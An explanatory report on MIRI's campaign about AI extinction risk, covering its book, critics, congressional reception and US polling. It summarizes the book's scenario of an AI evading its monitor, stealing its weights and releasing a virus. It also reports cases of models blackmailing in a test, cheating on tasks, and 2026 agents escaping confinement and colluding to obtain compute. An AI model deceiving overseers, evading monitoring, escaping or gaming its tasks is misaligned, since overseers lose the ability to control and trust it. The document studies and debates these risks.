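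Even readers who accepted Yudkowsky's explanation disagreed about whether he had been wise. One commenter on LessWrong granted that the article did not endorse nuclear attacks but was not surprised that people thought it did. The commenter recalled a story in which an airline passenger has to warn the crew of a fatal mistake. The passenger wants to speak as fast as possible but has to speak slowly enough to avoid seeming hysterical. Another commenter thought that force used by a state was still violence, whatever Yudkowsky called it, and respected him for speaking plainly about it. This commenter had signed none of the letters, partly because only the most ethical developers would obey without enforcement.

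### The question at the White House

The day after publication, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Some later accounts say a reporter asked President Biden about it, but the transcript published by the American Presidency Project shows that his press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, was taking the questions and called the questioner Peter. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, dates the briefing to a Friday, but the transcript and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* date it to Thursday, March 30.

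Doocy began with the open letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She repeated that there was a comprehensive process. After another exchange she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

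People drew very different lessons from the clip. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television hosts laugh off a comet that is about to destroy the Earth. RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* was optimistic about AI but also found nothing to laugh at. It expressed the fear that such warnings might persuade governments to halt a technology that could improve people's lives.

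The briefing is weak evidence of influence. Jean-Pierre gave the same answer about a six-month pause as about the end of the world. The only document she acknowledged ("We have seen the letter") was the Future of Life Institute's letter, a milder proposal that Yudkowsky had refused to sign, though Asher took her to mean a letter from MIRI. In his conversation with Patel that day, Yudkowsky said that nobody in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the problem. The article's bluntness did get its claim into the briefing room, but it also made the claim easy to laugh at. Doocy chose the most frightening sentence available, and a more cautious article would probably not have given him one.

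### Why MIRI put policy first

The article's clearest early effect on anyone's decisions was at MIRI itself. Before 2023 Yudkowsky had little patience with political solutions. In September 2021 he said that since the world was never going to coordinate well enough to shut down its computing industry, "we have a technical problem". In the discussion under his "death with dignity" post, he told people who hoped to stop AI through policy to try something easier first, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He argued that they would learn something useful if they succeeded and otherwise lose their illusions sooner.

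In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published on January 5, 2024, Bourgon gave two reasons for the reversal. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had grown more pessimistic after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more capable than some of its staff expected. In a poll the previous autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The second reason was that the public and policymakers had turned out to be more open to the argument than MIRI had thought, as the responses to the Bankless interview and the TIME article showed.

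From then on MIRI had three objectives. The most important was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep reckless actors from getting it. The other two were communications, which would serve that goal, and research, which would continue on a smaller scale. If governments would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical controls that would let them stop a dangerous project quickly if they later decided to. Bourgon also thought the groundwork might prove useful after an AI disaster that fell short of extinction, when frightened governments would be looking for a response.

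The update calls such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and recommends them because every other plan looked worse. When a LessWrong reviewer later traced how MIRI's strategy had changed, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that he now believed in policy: "There is just nothing else left." Bourgon's account differs a little, since it mentions a "glimmer of hope" in the public response, while Yudkowsky described running out of alternatives. MIRI seems to have needed both reasons to start campaigning, because despair about alignment alone had produced only the "death with dignity" post.

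The update also includes a dissent from someone at MIRI, who agreed that campaigning could help in the short term but thought the institute's real advantage was research. In the dissenter's view, government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for the danger, ideally backed by experiments, and MIRI might be unusually able to supply them. The dissenter expected more from persuading the companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. An outside critic on the effective altruism forum was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

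### The case for being blunt

On May 29, 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. Its stated objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI still wanted humanity to build superintelligence one day, but only once people knew how to do it safely.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Duleba expected many of them to lack the background to check MIRI's claims, so MIRI also had to reach the people policymakers turn to for advice, especially those with experience in national security. It did not expect to convince most recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials like to please their voters. It also planned to keep arguing with technical people, who were its strongest supporters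 and the only audience able to hold it to a high standard.

MIRI's strategy assumed that politicians, who build coalitions by trading concessions, would weaken any ordinary AI bill until it was useless. MIRI thought lawmakers would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they came to believe that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. She replied that many organizations were already doing this, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public, which left a gap MIRI could fill. She also thought that audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when someone was manipulating them.

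MIRI is a 501(c)(3), an American tax-exempt charity, so the law limits how much it may lobby and forbids it to back candidates. Duleba could ask readers to vote with the risk in mind but could not tell them whom to vote for, and MIRI relied on groups with other legal structures for much of the direct advocacy. MIRI also chose to leave protests to others. It left demos of frightening AI abilities to others too, because the abilities it feared most would appear too late to demonstrate. It also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

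Critics of this approach mostly accept that MIRI believes what it says, but they object that an extreme demand uses up credibility a campaigner will need later. A supporter of the new strategy, for instance, praised Bourgon's calm manner on a Politico podcast and hoped Yudkowsky would learn from it, because the TIME article had not seemed professional enough. Another reader asked whether a weaker step that governments would take wouldn't be better than a stronger one they would never take, especially if it made the next step easier.

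*You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticizes a related tactic, in which campaigners make an extreme demand to make lesser ones look moderate. One of its examples is the slogan "defund the police". A reader replied that someone who sincerely supported the slogan would mislead people by asking only for moderate reform. MIRI's defence is close to this. Yudkowsky asked for a worldwide shutdown because he wanted one, not because he hoped to get a six-month pause. If he had asked only for the pause, listeners would reasonably have concluded that he thought it was enough. MIRI's approach does have something in common with the tactic, though, because Duleba also wrote that putting unpopular measures into public debate helps even if most people don't support them.

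Bluntness can help a speaker's credibility as well as hurt it. A LessWrong commenter noticed that many people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, suspected the open letter of being a ploy by companies that were losing the AI race. It would be hard to suspect the same motive behind a demand to shut down the whole industry for good. The commenter still planned to sign the letter and saw no conflict between supporting a modest proposal and saying it was not enough.

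How much MIRI risks by being blunt depends on how much a compromise would help. If only a worldwide halt can prevent extinction, a mild law that MIRI's tone helped to defeat would not have saved anyone. If alignment is easier than MIRI thinks, or weaker AI can help with it, that law might have gained useful time or caught a dangerous system, and losing it would matter a great deal. One reader, who put the risk at about 1%, argued that Yudkowsky's proposals were deranged at that level but that everyone ought to support them if the risk were 50% or more. So people who disagree about MIRI's tone are often disagreeing about the danger, and more public relations advice will not settle that disagreement.

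MIRI does see value in some partial measures, however. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than none, and a government could adopt the off switch without believing that AI will cause extinction. To get such measures adopted, MIRI needs officials to listen before they accept its whole argument, so a reputation for extremism could hurt it by its own standards. Duleba thought a lasting reputation as "straight shooters" was worth losing some invitations. She also acknowledged that MIRI was new to this work and was probably making mistakes.

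### A quiet year

Outsiders saw little of MIRI's campaign in 2024. Roko, a longtime participant in rationalist forums, asked on the effective altruism forum what MIRI was doing, since its website listed a workshop from 2018 and a few papers from 2015, 2020 and 2021. A member of MIRI's communications team answered that it had been quiet in large part because it was working on changing direction. MIRI was also putting most of its communications effort into what it called "rock" content, such as books and websites that would stay useful for years, rather than "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that follow the news.

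Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* gives a fuller and franker account. The team began the year with two people, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. Bensinger had handled most of MIRI's communications work alone since 2014. By the end of April the team had hired three more people, including Howe. It revived the newsletter, and Yudkowsky appeared on PBS News Hour in August. But journalists were asking for fewer interviews than in 2023, when MIRI could not meet the demand. The team's writers also began helping MIRI's new technical governance team finish its papers. That team studied how a halt might work and later produced MIRI's draft treaty.

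MIRI's staff disagreed about whom they were addressing, and this was a major obstacle. Everyone wanted a global halt, but Howe was surprised by how much they differed about what would persuade people. Senior staff had spent years arguing with clever technical people and knew the many ways such readers could misunderstand the case. The new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to more ordinary audiences, who might not follow a technical argument at all. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was holding up publication. The team tried to settle it with a retreat in August, quick tests of different messages, and long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI.

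MIRI planned to launch its redesigned website in 2024 but opened it in early 2025, with a plain-language explanation of the danger. Problems with developers and changes of strategy delayed the site, but the text was the hardest part, as it was in the team's work generally. MIRI wanted to be approachable without losing precision, and it made many false starts.

At the end of the year Duleba stopped managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, whose time was still scarce. Some of her colleagues were disappointed by how little they had published, and Howe wrote that in 2025 they would rather err toward speaking in time, even if they were not fully satisfied with the wording. They also had larger projects they could not yet describe in detail. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) mentioned one of them, a forthcoming book.

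## The 2025 bestseller on extinction risk

In September 16, 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book MIRI had been preparing in 2024. They wrote it for people who had never followed the debate about AI, and they end it by demanding a worldwide halt, as Yudkowsky had in TIME. The book soon reached the New York Times bestseller list, but its sales are much easier to show than any effect on readers' views.

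### The argument

The book's thesis is more qualified than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all like today's. They do not think the chatbots of 2025 could kill everyone, and, as Kraus points out, they say little about when superintelligence will come. They are sure only that somebody will build one unless governments step in. Their reasons are that companies are openly trying, AI that does AI research would speed them up, and nothing in physics stops a machine from thinking better than a brain. They also see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a free article that MIRI produced separately from the book, illustrates this with the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never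 losing to the best within a year.

The book's case against building a superintelligence starts from the fact that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. It compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. The book argues that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks will pursue goals persistently, just as a chess engine acts as though it wants to win, but it does not claim that such a system has feelings.

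Nobody can choose what a grown system ends up wanting. Evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception, and some chose celibacy in monasteries. The authors apply the point to AI with a story, retold by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink locks people in cages and forces them to chat all day and sound delighted. The authors call this unrealistically simple and add complications. If Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, it has no use for humans and kills them. If some meaningless string of characters excites it more than any conversation, it spends eternity having other AIs send it that string. They expect real training to produce many such quirks at once. While Mink is still weak, it will tell its makers that it wants good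 conversations with people, because that answer keeps them happy.

The book argues that a superintelligence with such goals would then win any conflict with humanity, and compares the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable as an example. While working on hard mathematics, Sable learns to think in a way that the program monitoring it cannot follow. It hides instructions in the updates to its maker's consumer product, and copies of it steal its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and pay for computing power with hacked cryptocurrency. Later it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month afterwards. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more chips and let AI run much of the economy. Once Sable can keep the power on without people, it has no reason to keep them alive. The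 book presents this as one way things might go and does not claim to know the details.

They also explain why engineers could not just fix the problem when it appeared. An alignment method has to work on the first system capable of killing everyone, but engineers can test it only on systems too weak to do so. Space probes pose a similar problem because a fault may show up only after launch. Nuclear reactors can run away faster than their operators can react, and computer security has to hold against an attacker looking for a case nobody thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment combines all three problems.

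Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, and that only a treaty can ensure nobody does. Their proposal adds detail to the one Yudkowsky made in TIME in 2023. Governments would inspect every large collection of GPUs, allow people without a licence to own only a few, and ban research that makes training more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades. Since no country wants to stop alone, they first ask leaders only to say publicly that their countries would be open to such a treaty.

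### The launch

MIRI announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication, and began asking people to preorder it. Preorders normally count towards first-week sales, so they can put a book on a bestseller list at once. MIRI called them "exceptionally helpful" and offered buyers two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why. It also held a competition to design advertisements. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee who was not involved in the book posted *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assuring readers who found Yudkowsky arrogant that this book was measured and not condescending.

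In a later newsletter, MIRI (2026) thanked its existing supporters for their part in the book's success, saying that without them "we might never have gotten on The New York Times bestseller list".

MIRI sought endorsements from well outside the rationalist community. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Suzanne Spaulding, a former Homeland Security official, praised advance copies. MIRI (2025) also lists endorsements from a retired three-star general, several former directors at the White House National Security Council, the geneticist George Church, Bernanke and Bengio. Public support came from people who agree on little else, including the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the commentator Matt Yglesias and Steve Bannon. Officials who might have dismissed a book by two Berkeley researchers could see that a general had taken it seriously, and the range of supporters made it hard to call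 the cause left-wing or right-wing.

Endorsements are weaker evidence that the book persuaded anyone. Bengio was already warning of extinction, and a person can recommend a book without believing its title. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that, having failed to see as far ahead as the authors, "the least I can do is update", and he urged his readers to do the same. He did change his mind, but he was crediting the authors with foresight, so the progress of AI may have moved him more than anything in the book.

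Around the time of publication, the authors gave interviews to shows and hosts including Ezra Klein, Sam Harris, the science YouTuber Hank Green and the political show Breaking Points. MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book might put some people off, but that somebody had to say what was happening "and then see how the world responds."

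A long online supplement addressed readers' objections, which let the authors keep the book short and free of technical detail. They published a draft treaty with notes on the same site. On release day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) added discussion questions for reading groups and offered to consider supplying them with copies. Others made videos for people who would never buy the book. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, released one covering the disaster story and the main arguments, and MIRI reported another by the animation channel Rational Animations on why alignment is hard.

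### What reviewers disputed

The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible named the book among the best of the year. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the year's scariest book and argued that the only question that matters about such a claim is whether it is true. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it easier to read than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explain and examples that do not quite make sense.

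Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminded Guardian readers of failed prophecies from Malthus to the millennium bug, and of Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Alexander thinks the real obstacle to persuasion is that people hear many predictions that would change everything if true, about falling sperm counts or dying bees, and ignore nearly all of them. This habit is often wise, since governments that panicked about overpopulation sterilized millions of people by force. But it also left the United States unprepared for COVID. Alexander suspects that the book concentrates on a step few readers doubt, the claim that AI will end up with the wrong goals, when it needed to explain why AI deserves an exception from the habit.

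Kraus does doubt that step, because evolution had no engineer who could stop it halfway, run tests and make changes, and no companies that needed a product to work and obey the law. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, take the objection further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that natural selection can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly, so it resembles an upbringing more than evolution. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

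A forum user, S.K., reposted their essay on LessWrong, replying that upbringing has a much worse record with extramarital sex. Both examples are fair. Upbringing is good at shaping what people profess but less good at controlling what they do when tempted, and how it acts when tempted matters more for an AI that might one day have the power to do as it likes.

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares place a lot of hope in using AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help people see inside other systems, but point out that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds this too strong, because it rules out any period in which AI is capable enough to produce useful ideas and still safe enough to use. Yudkowsky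 and Soares would need to show that no such period can exist, and an argument from analogy can hardly do that.

Even a misaligned superintelligence might lose, and Kraus reads the Sable story as a list of opportunities to stop it. The company could have treated Sable's strange new way of thinking as a warning, guarded the weights better and had cheap AI models read everything Sable wrote. Biology laboratories could have tightened their security. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI agents with an interest in preventing a takeover. The authors reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might make a deal among themselves that excludes humans. Their reply depends on the earlier claim about goals. If developers can align most agents even roughly, collusion becomes much harder, so the answer to Kraus's second question depends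 partly on the answer to the first.

The deepest disagreement is over how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Alexander, who puts the risk of catastrophe below 25% and worked on AI 2027, objects that the authors give Sable a new technique that makes it much more intelligent when it runs on more chips. To him it looks like an invention that exactly justifies their differences with moderates, who expect many competing systems to improve over several years. He says that if the authors believe in such a jump, they should have defended it at length, and if they don't, he cannot see why it is in the story. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point using the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice and correct problems.

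In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that speed matters less than it seems. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would make little difference how quickly the dragons grew, because the adults would join forces and burn their captors either way. This answer works only if nothing people learn from young dragons helps with grown ones. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an exchange on this point. One participant agreed that a setting where mistakes are fatal differs from one where they are not, but noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares are right only if the difference makes alignment methods fail, and showing that a difference exists is not enough to establish that.

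Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu consider the book's method closer to theology than to science. Their most serious charge is that no observation could count against its theory. They complain that the main chapter on misalignment has some 800 words of conversation between aliens and over 1,400 about the company that makes Mink, but cites practically no research on real systems. The supplement does list real cases, including a model that blackmailed someone in a test, models that cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". The critics reply that these are human vices and therefore evidence against alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour by AI systems as only weak evidence against their theory, because training rewarded friendly answers. The critics compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning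 to poison everyone.

S.K. replies that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so it means little that nobody has caught one plotting a takeover. Some behaviour does look alien, such as one ChatGPT model's fixation on spirals. Even human drives would not be very reassuring, given what humans have done. The biscuit comparison is also incomplete, because nobody repeatedly trained the colleague to seem generous.

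None of this fully answers the charge. If a weak system's good behaviour counts for almost nothing and its bad behaviour counts as confirmation, nothing people could observe before it was too late would count against the theory. A fairer test is whether the fixes that work on one generation of AI keep working on the next, more capable one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the record so far supports their side, because OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The book's theory is consistent with such progress right up to the point where a system could defeat humanity, so a good record should lower a reader's estimate of the danger without bringing it to zero.

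The case for a halt does not depend on the near-certainty of the title, so a reader could reject that part of the argument and still want the treaty. S.K. argues that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, it would still be wrong to build it. Kraus thinks the authors are overconfident but writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Alexander finds the treaty reasonable on the authors' assumptions. However, he thinks they say too much about chip inspections and bombing, which gives hostile readers an easy target, and too little about how to get the major powers to agree.

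### Sales and readers

The book reached number 8 on the New York Times nonfiction list and then peaked at number 7. A place on the list shows how a book sold in a particular week compared with other books, but not how many copies it sold, and MIRI, which reports the rank, gives no sales figure. The rank also counts people new to the subject together with LessWrong readers who ordered the book in June. Because MIRI worked hard to collect advance orders and credits its supporters with getting the book onto the list, the rank partly measures how well organized an existing audience was. It doesn't show how many buyers read the book or were persuaded by it.

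Sales may be the wrong measure. Alexander expected tens of thousands of people to see the full argument, but he also considered a more cynical view, that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz" and the authors needed a bestseller mainly to get invited onto television and podcasts. MIRI's accounts fit this view fairly well. The authors had warned that they would probably never "see a dime", and in December 2025 MIRI said that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had brought in. MIRI considered the money well spent if the book raised an alarm.

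Around 2010, Yudkowsky began a free online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Alexander and others thought a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, though its success would not have shown up on a bestseller list. Fifteen years later, Alexander still meets MIT students who publicly credit their advisers for their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the novel. If the new book also has its effect through a few readers who change their careers, nobody will be able to measure that effect for years.

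By March 2026 the book was on sale in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian. MIRI announced Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions for that spring and expected German and Mandarin ones later in the year. The Mandarin edition may matter most, since the authors want a treaty that would be useless without China.

### The book in Congress

MIRI's boldest claim for the book is that members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. MIRI did not name them or say what they had thought before, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them went on to act differently. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner makes a more modest claim, that the endorsements make it easier to get the attention of people in government. The campaigner also credits the scientists' 2023 statement on extinction and Hinton's Nobel Prize. Because all three help with access, it is hard to tell how much the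 book adds.

The best public evidence concerns Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California. At a hearing in January 2026, he held up a copy of the book, recommended it and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised. In late February he announced that he was pushing legislation to keep AI controllable, and MIRI reports that the full announcement refers to the book. His public endorsement and proposal go further than private praise.

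Sherman was already worried in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened, and did not get the idea from Yudkowsky and Soares. In a speech that year, he said that engineered intelligence might be a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He described computers that help to design better computers, and cited experts who expected machines to exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. Some rationalists learned of the speech only after the hearing and were dismayed that they had missed him for so long. They had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody had been looking for sympathetic legislators.

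The book may still have affected when Sherman acted, or how he presented his case. He had worried about the issue for two decades and could use a new bestseller whose six-word title sums up the argument. That would be limited influence, since he already held the view. His proposal also does not include the book's main demand. MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign that policymakers were starting to recognize the danger, but pointed out that it was domestic and that the problem needs an international agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares also briefed Senator Sanders in early 2026, and his later bill went much further.

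### The authors' assessment a year later

On September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They cited its immediate bestseller status, the range of people who had praised it, and Sherman as signs of the book's success. These show visibility and access, and the group did not present them as proof that any government had changed its policy.

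They had more to say about the technology. AI agents could now do programming tasks that take a person hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack about as well as a national government, and in April the company started a project to prevent the security crisis this threatened. In May, agents at OpenAI began breaking out of confinement and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August outsiders learned that the incidents had been much worse than it had implied. Over the summer, groups of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and obtain computing resources.

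Some of these incidents resemble the opening of the Sable story, which weakens Kraus's complaint that the story assumes an implausibly careless company. But they support Kraus on another point, because nobody in the story ever suspects the AI, whereas in 2026 people found out within months and began to argue about what to do. The incidents do not settle the dispute over evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to capable systems that pursued aims their makers never intended, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu had already listed this kind of cheating among the risks they found plausible, because existing systems did it too.

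## Whether public beliefs about AI risk changed

Americans worry about AI more than they did in 2022, but most of the rise in general unease happened by 2023, before MIRI's campaign, its book and AI 2027. Worry about extinction fell after 2023 and then recovered. By September 2026 it had risen sharply among liberals but not among conservatives. Few voters rank AI among their most important issues.

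### Worry about extinction

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race". It has repeated the question since, so the results can be used to measure changes in belief. The trade publication MarketingProfs reported the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) compared the two results from 2025.

| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Reported by |
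|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | YouGov |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | YouGov |
| November 27 to December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | YouGov |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | YouGov |

The series begins five days after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, so it can't show what people thought before the rationalist voices reached a mass audience. Concern then fell ten points to its lowest level at the end of 2024, a year in which MIRI published little. Worry may have faded because campaigners went quiet, as the influence view would suggest, or because the shock of ChatGPT wore off. Concern recovered in 2025, before the book came out. AI 2027 appeared between the March and June polls, but the six-point rise between them barely exceeds the margin of error on the difference,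 which is nearly 6 points because each poll has a margin of about 4.

In 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried, a higher share than among others. This could be because the argument about AI risk persuades people who hear it, or because worried people read more about AI.

Later in April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about several possible causes of extinction. Nearly half were again concerned about AI, but at least four other causes each concerned more people.

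The largest change appears when YouGov divides people by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. Views on AI risk more generally now also differ by party. In a September 18–21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

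The split between liberals and conservatives is some evidence against the idea that the book and the interviews persuaded the public directly. The book had prominent supporters on the right as well as the left, so conservatives should have moved too. It seems more likely that people followed politicians, since most of the members of Congress who spoke up in September 2026 were Democrats and President Trump dismissed the calls for new rules. Rationalists could still have influenced liberals through those politicians, as Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Sanders months earlier.

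Other pollsters get very different levels of concern because they ask different questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported that 73% of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the exact wording: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A person can worry that something "could potentially threaten" survival without expecting it to happen, so the gap between YouGov's 43% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that concern rose by 30 points.

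Voters gave similar answers to a similarly loose question three years earlier. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report from that August, says that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. That question was about belief rather than concern, and the poll covered registered voters rather than all adults. Still, the 73% looks much less like a product of the campaign given that about three-quarters of voters in both parties already accepted the possibility in 2023.

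Far fewer people agree when the question is stricter. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked people whether they agreed with the book's thesis that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. In the same poll, 83% agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that AI does not know what love or friendship means. YouGov did not tell respondents that the statements came from Yudkowsky and the Pope. Many people may have trouble imagining the danger, since 43% thought AI currently reasons worse than humans and only 17% thought it reasons better.

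The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a similar result from a different question. In its survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken on almost the same days, 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI. So within a few months in 2026, polls found that between about a fifth and three-quarters of Americans took the danger of extinction seriously, depending on the wording. For a claim as extreme as Yudkowsky's, 22% is a lot of people, but without an earlier poll on the same statement, nobody can tell how many of them the book persuaded.

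The 73% also includes people whose fears have little to do with the rationalist argument. When Quinnipiac asked what concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly warn about the second. Someone who fears a terrorist using a chatbot may favour some of the same laws without having accepted, or even heard, the argument that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control.

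### General unease, jobs and data centres

Pew Research Center (2026) has the clearest record of how Americans feel about AI in general. The share who are more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

The jump came soon after the release of ChatGPT and in the same year as the TIME article and Hinton's warnings, and Pew's figures can't separate their effects. The lack of change afterwards is harder to reconcile with a campaign that changed public opinion, because that period includes MIRI's turn to policy, AI 2027 and the book. However, Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was mildly uneasy in 2023 and is now terrified would give the same answer both times. Pew also finished its latest survey more than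 two months before the resignations and warnings of September 2026.

Other pollsters found more movement. According to Gallup (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University, which asks about harm in people's daily lives, recorded an increase from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, followed by 53% in September. A month of alarming news about AI had apparently not changed what people expected from it day to day.

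Roser compared five surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew put the question to a random panel. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its extinction series would not have met Roser's standard. The trend may still be informative if any bias in the panel stayed about the same from year to year, but nobody can be sure that it did.

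Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, and most already thought so before September 2026. A Fox News poll in January found 59% held this view, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov found 71% in early May and 65% a few weeks later. An AP-NORC poll in October found 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). That is within the range of the earlier polls, so it does not indicate a sudden change.

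More people want to slow AI development than halt it. When Quinnipiac offered people four policies for AI companies, 47% preferred slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also summarized its own September poll as a wish to slow AI down but not stop it. MIRI would probably be pleased that 30% supported a halt, though its treaty would last for decades and a safety evaluation might take a few months. Milder regulation has much broader support, with 86% in the Quinnipiac poll saying they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed the companies down.

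Worry about jobs has grown faster than general unease. Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reported a larger shift in Quinnipiac's polls. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. This personal worry seems to have grown only recently, since YouGov found workers' worry about losing their own jobs or hours steady at about 35% from July 2023 to June 2025.

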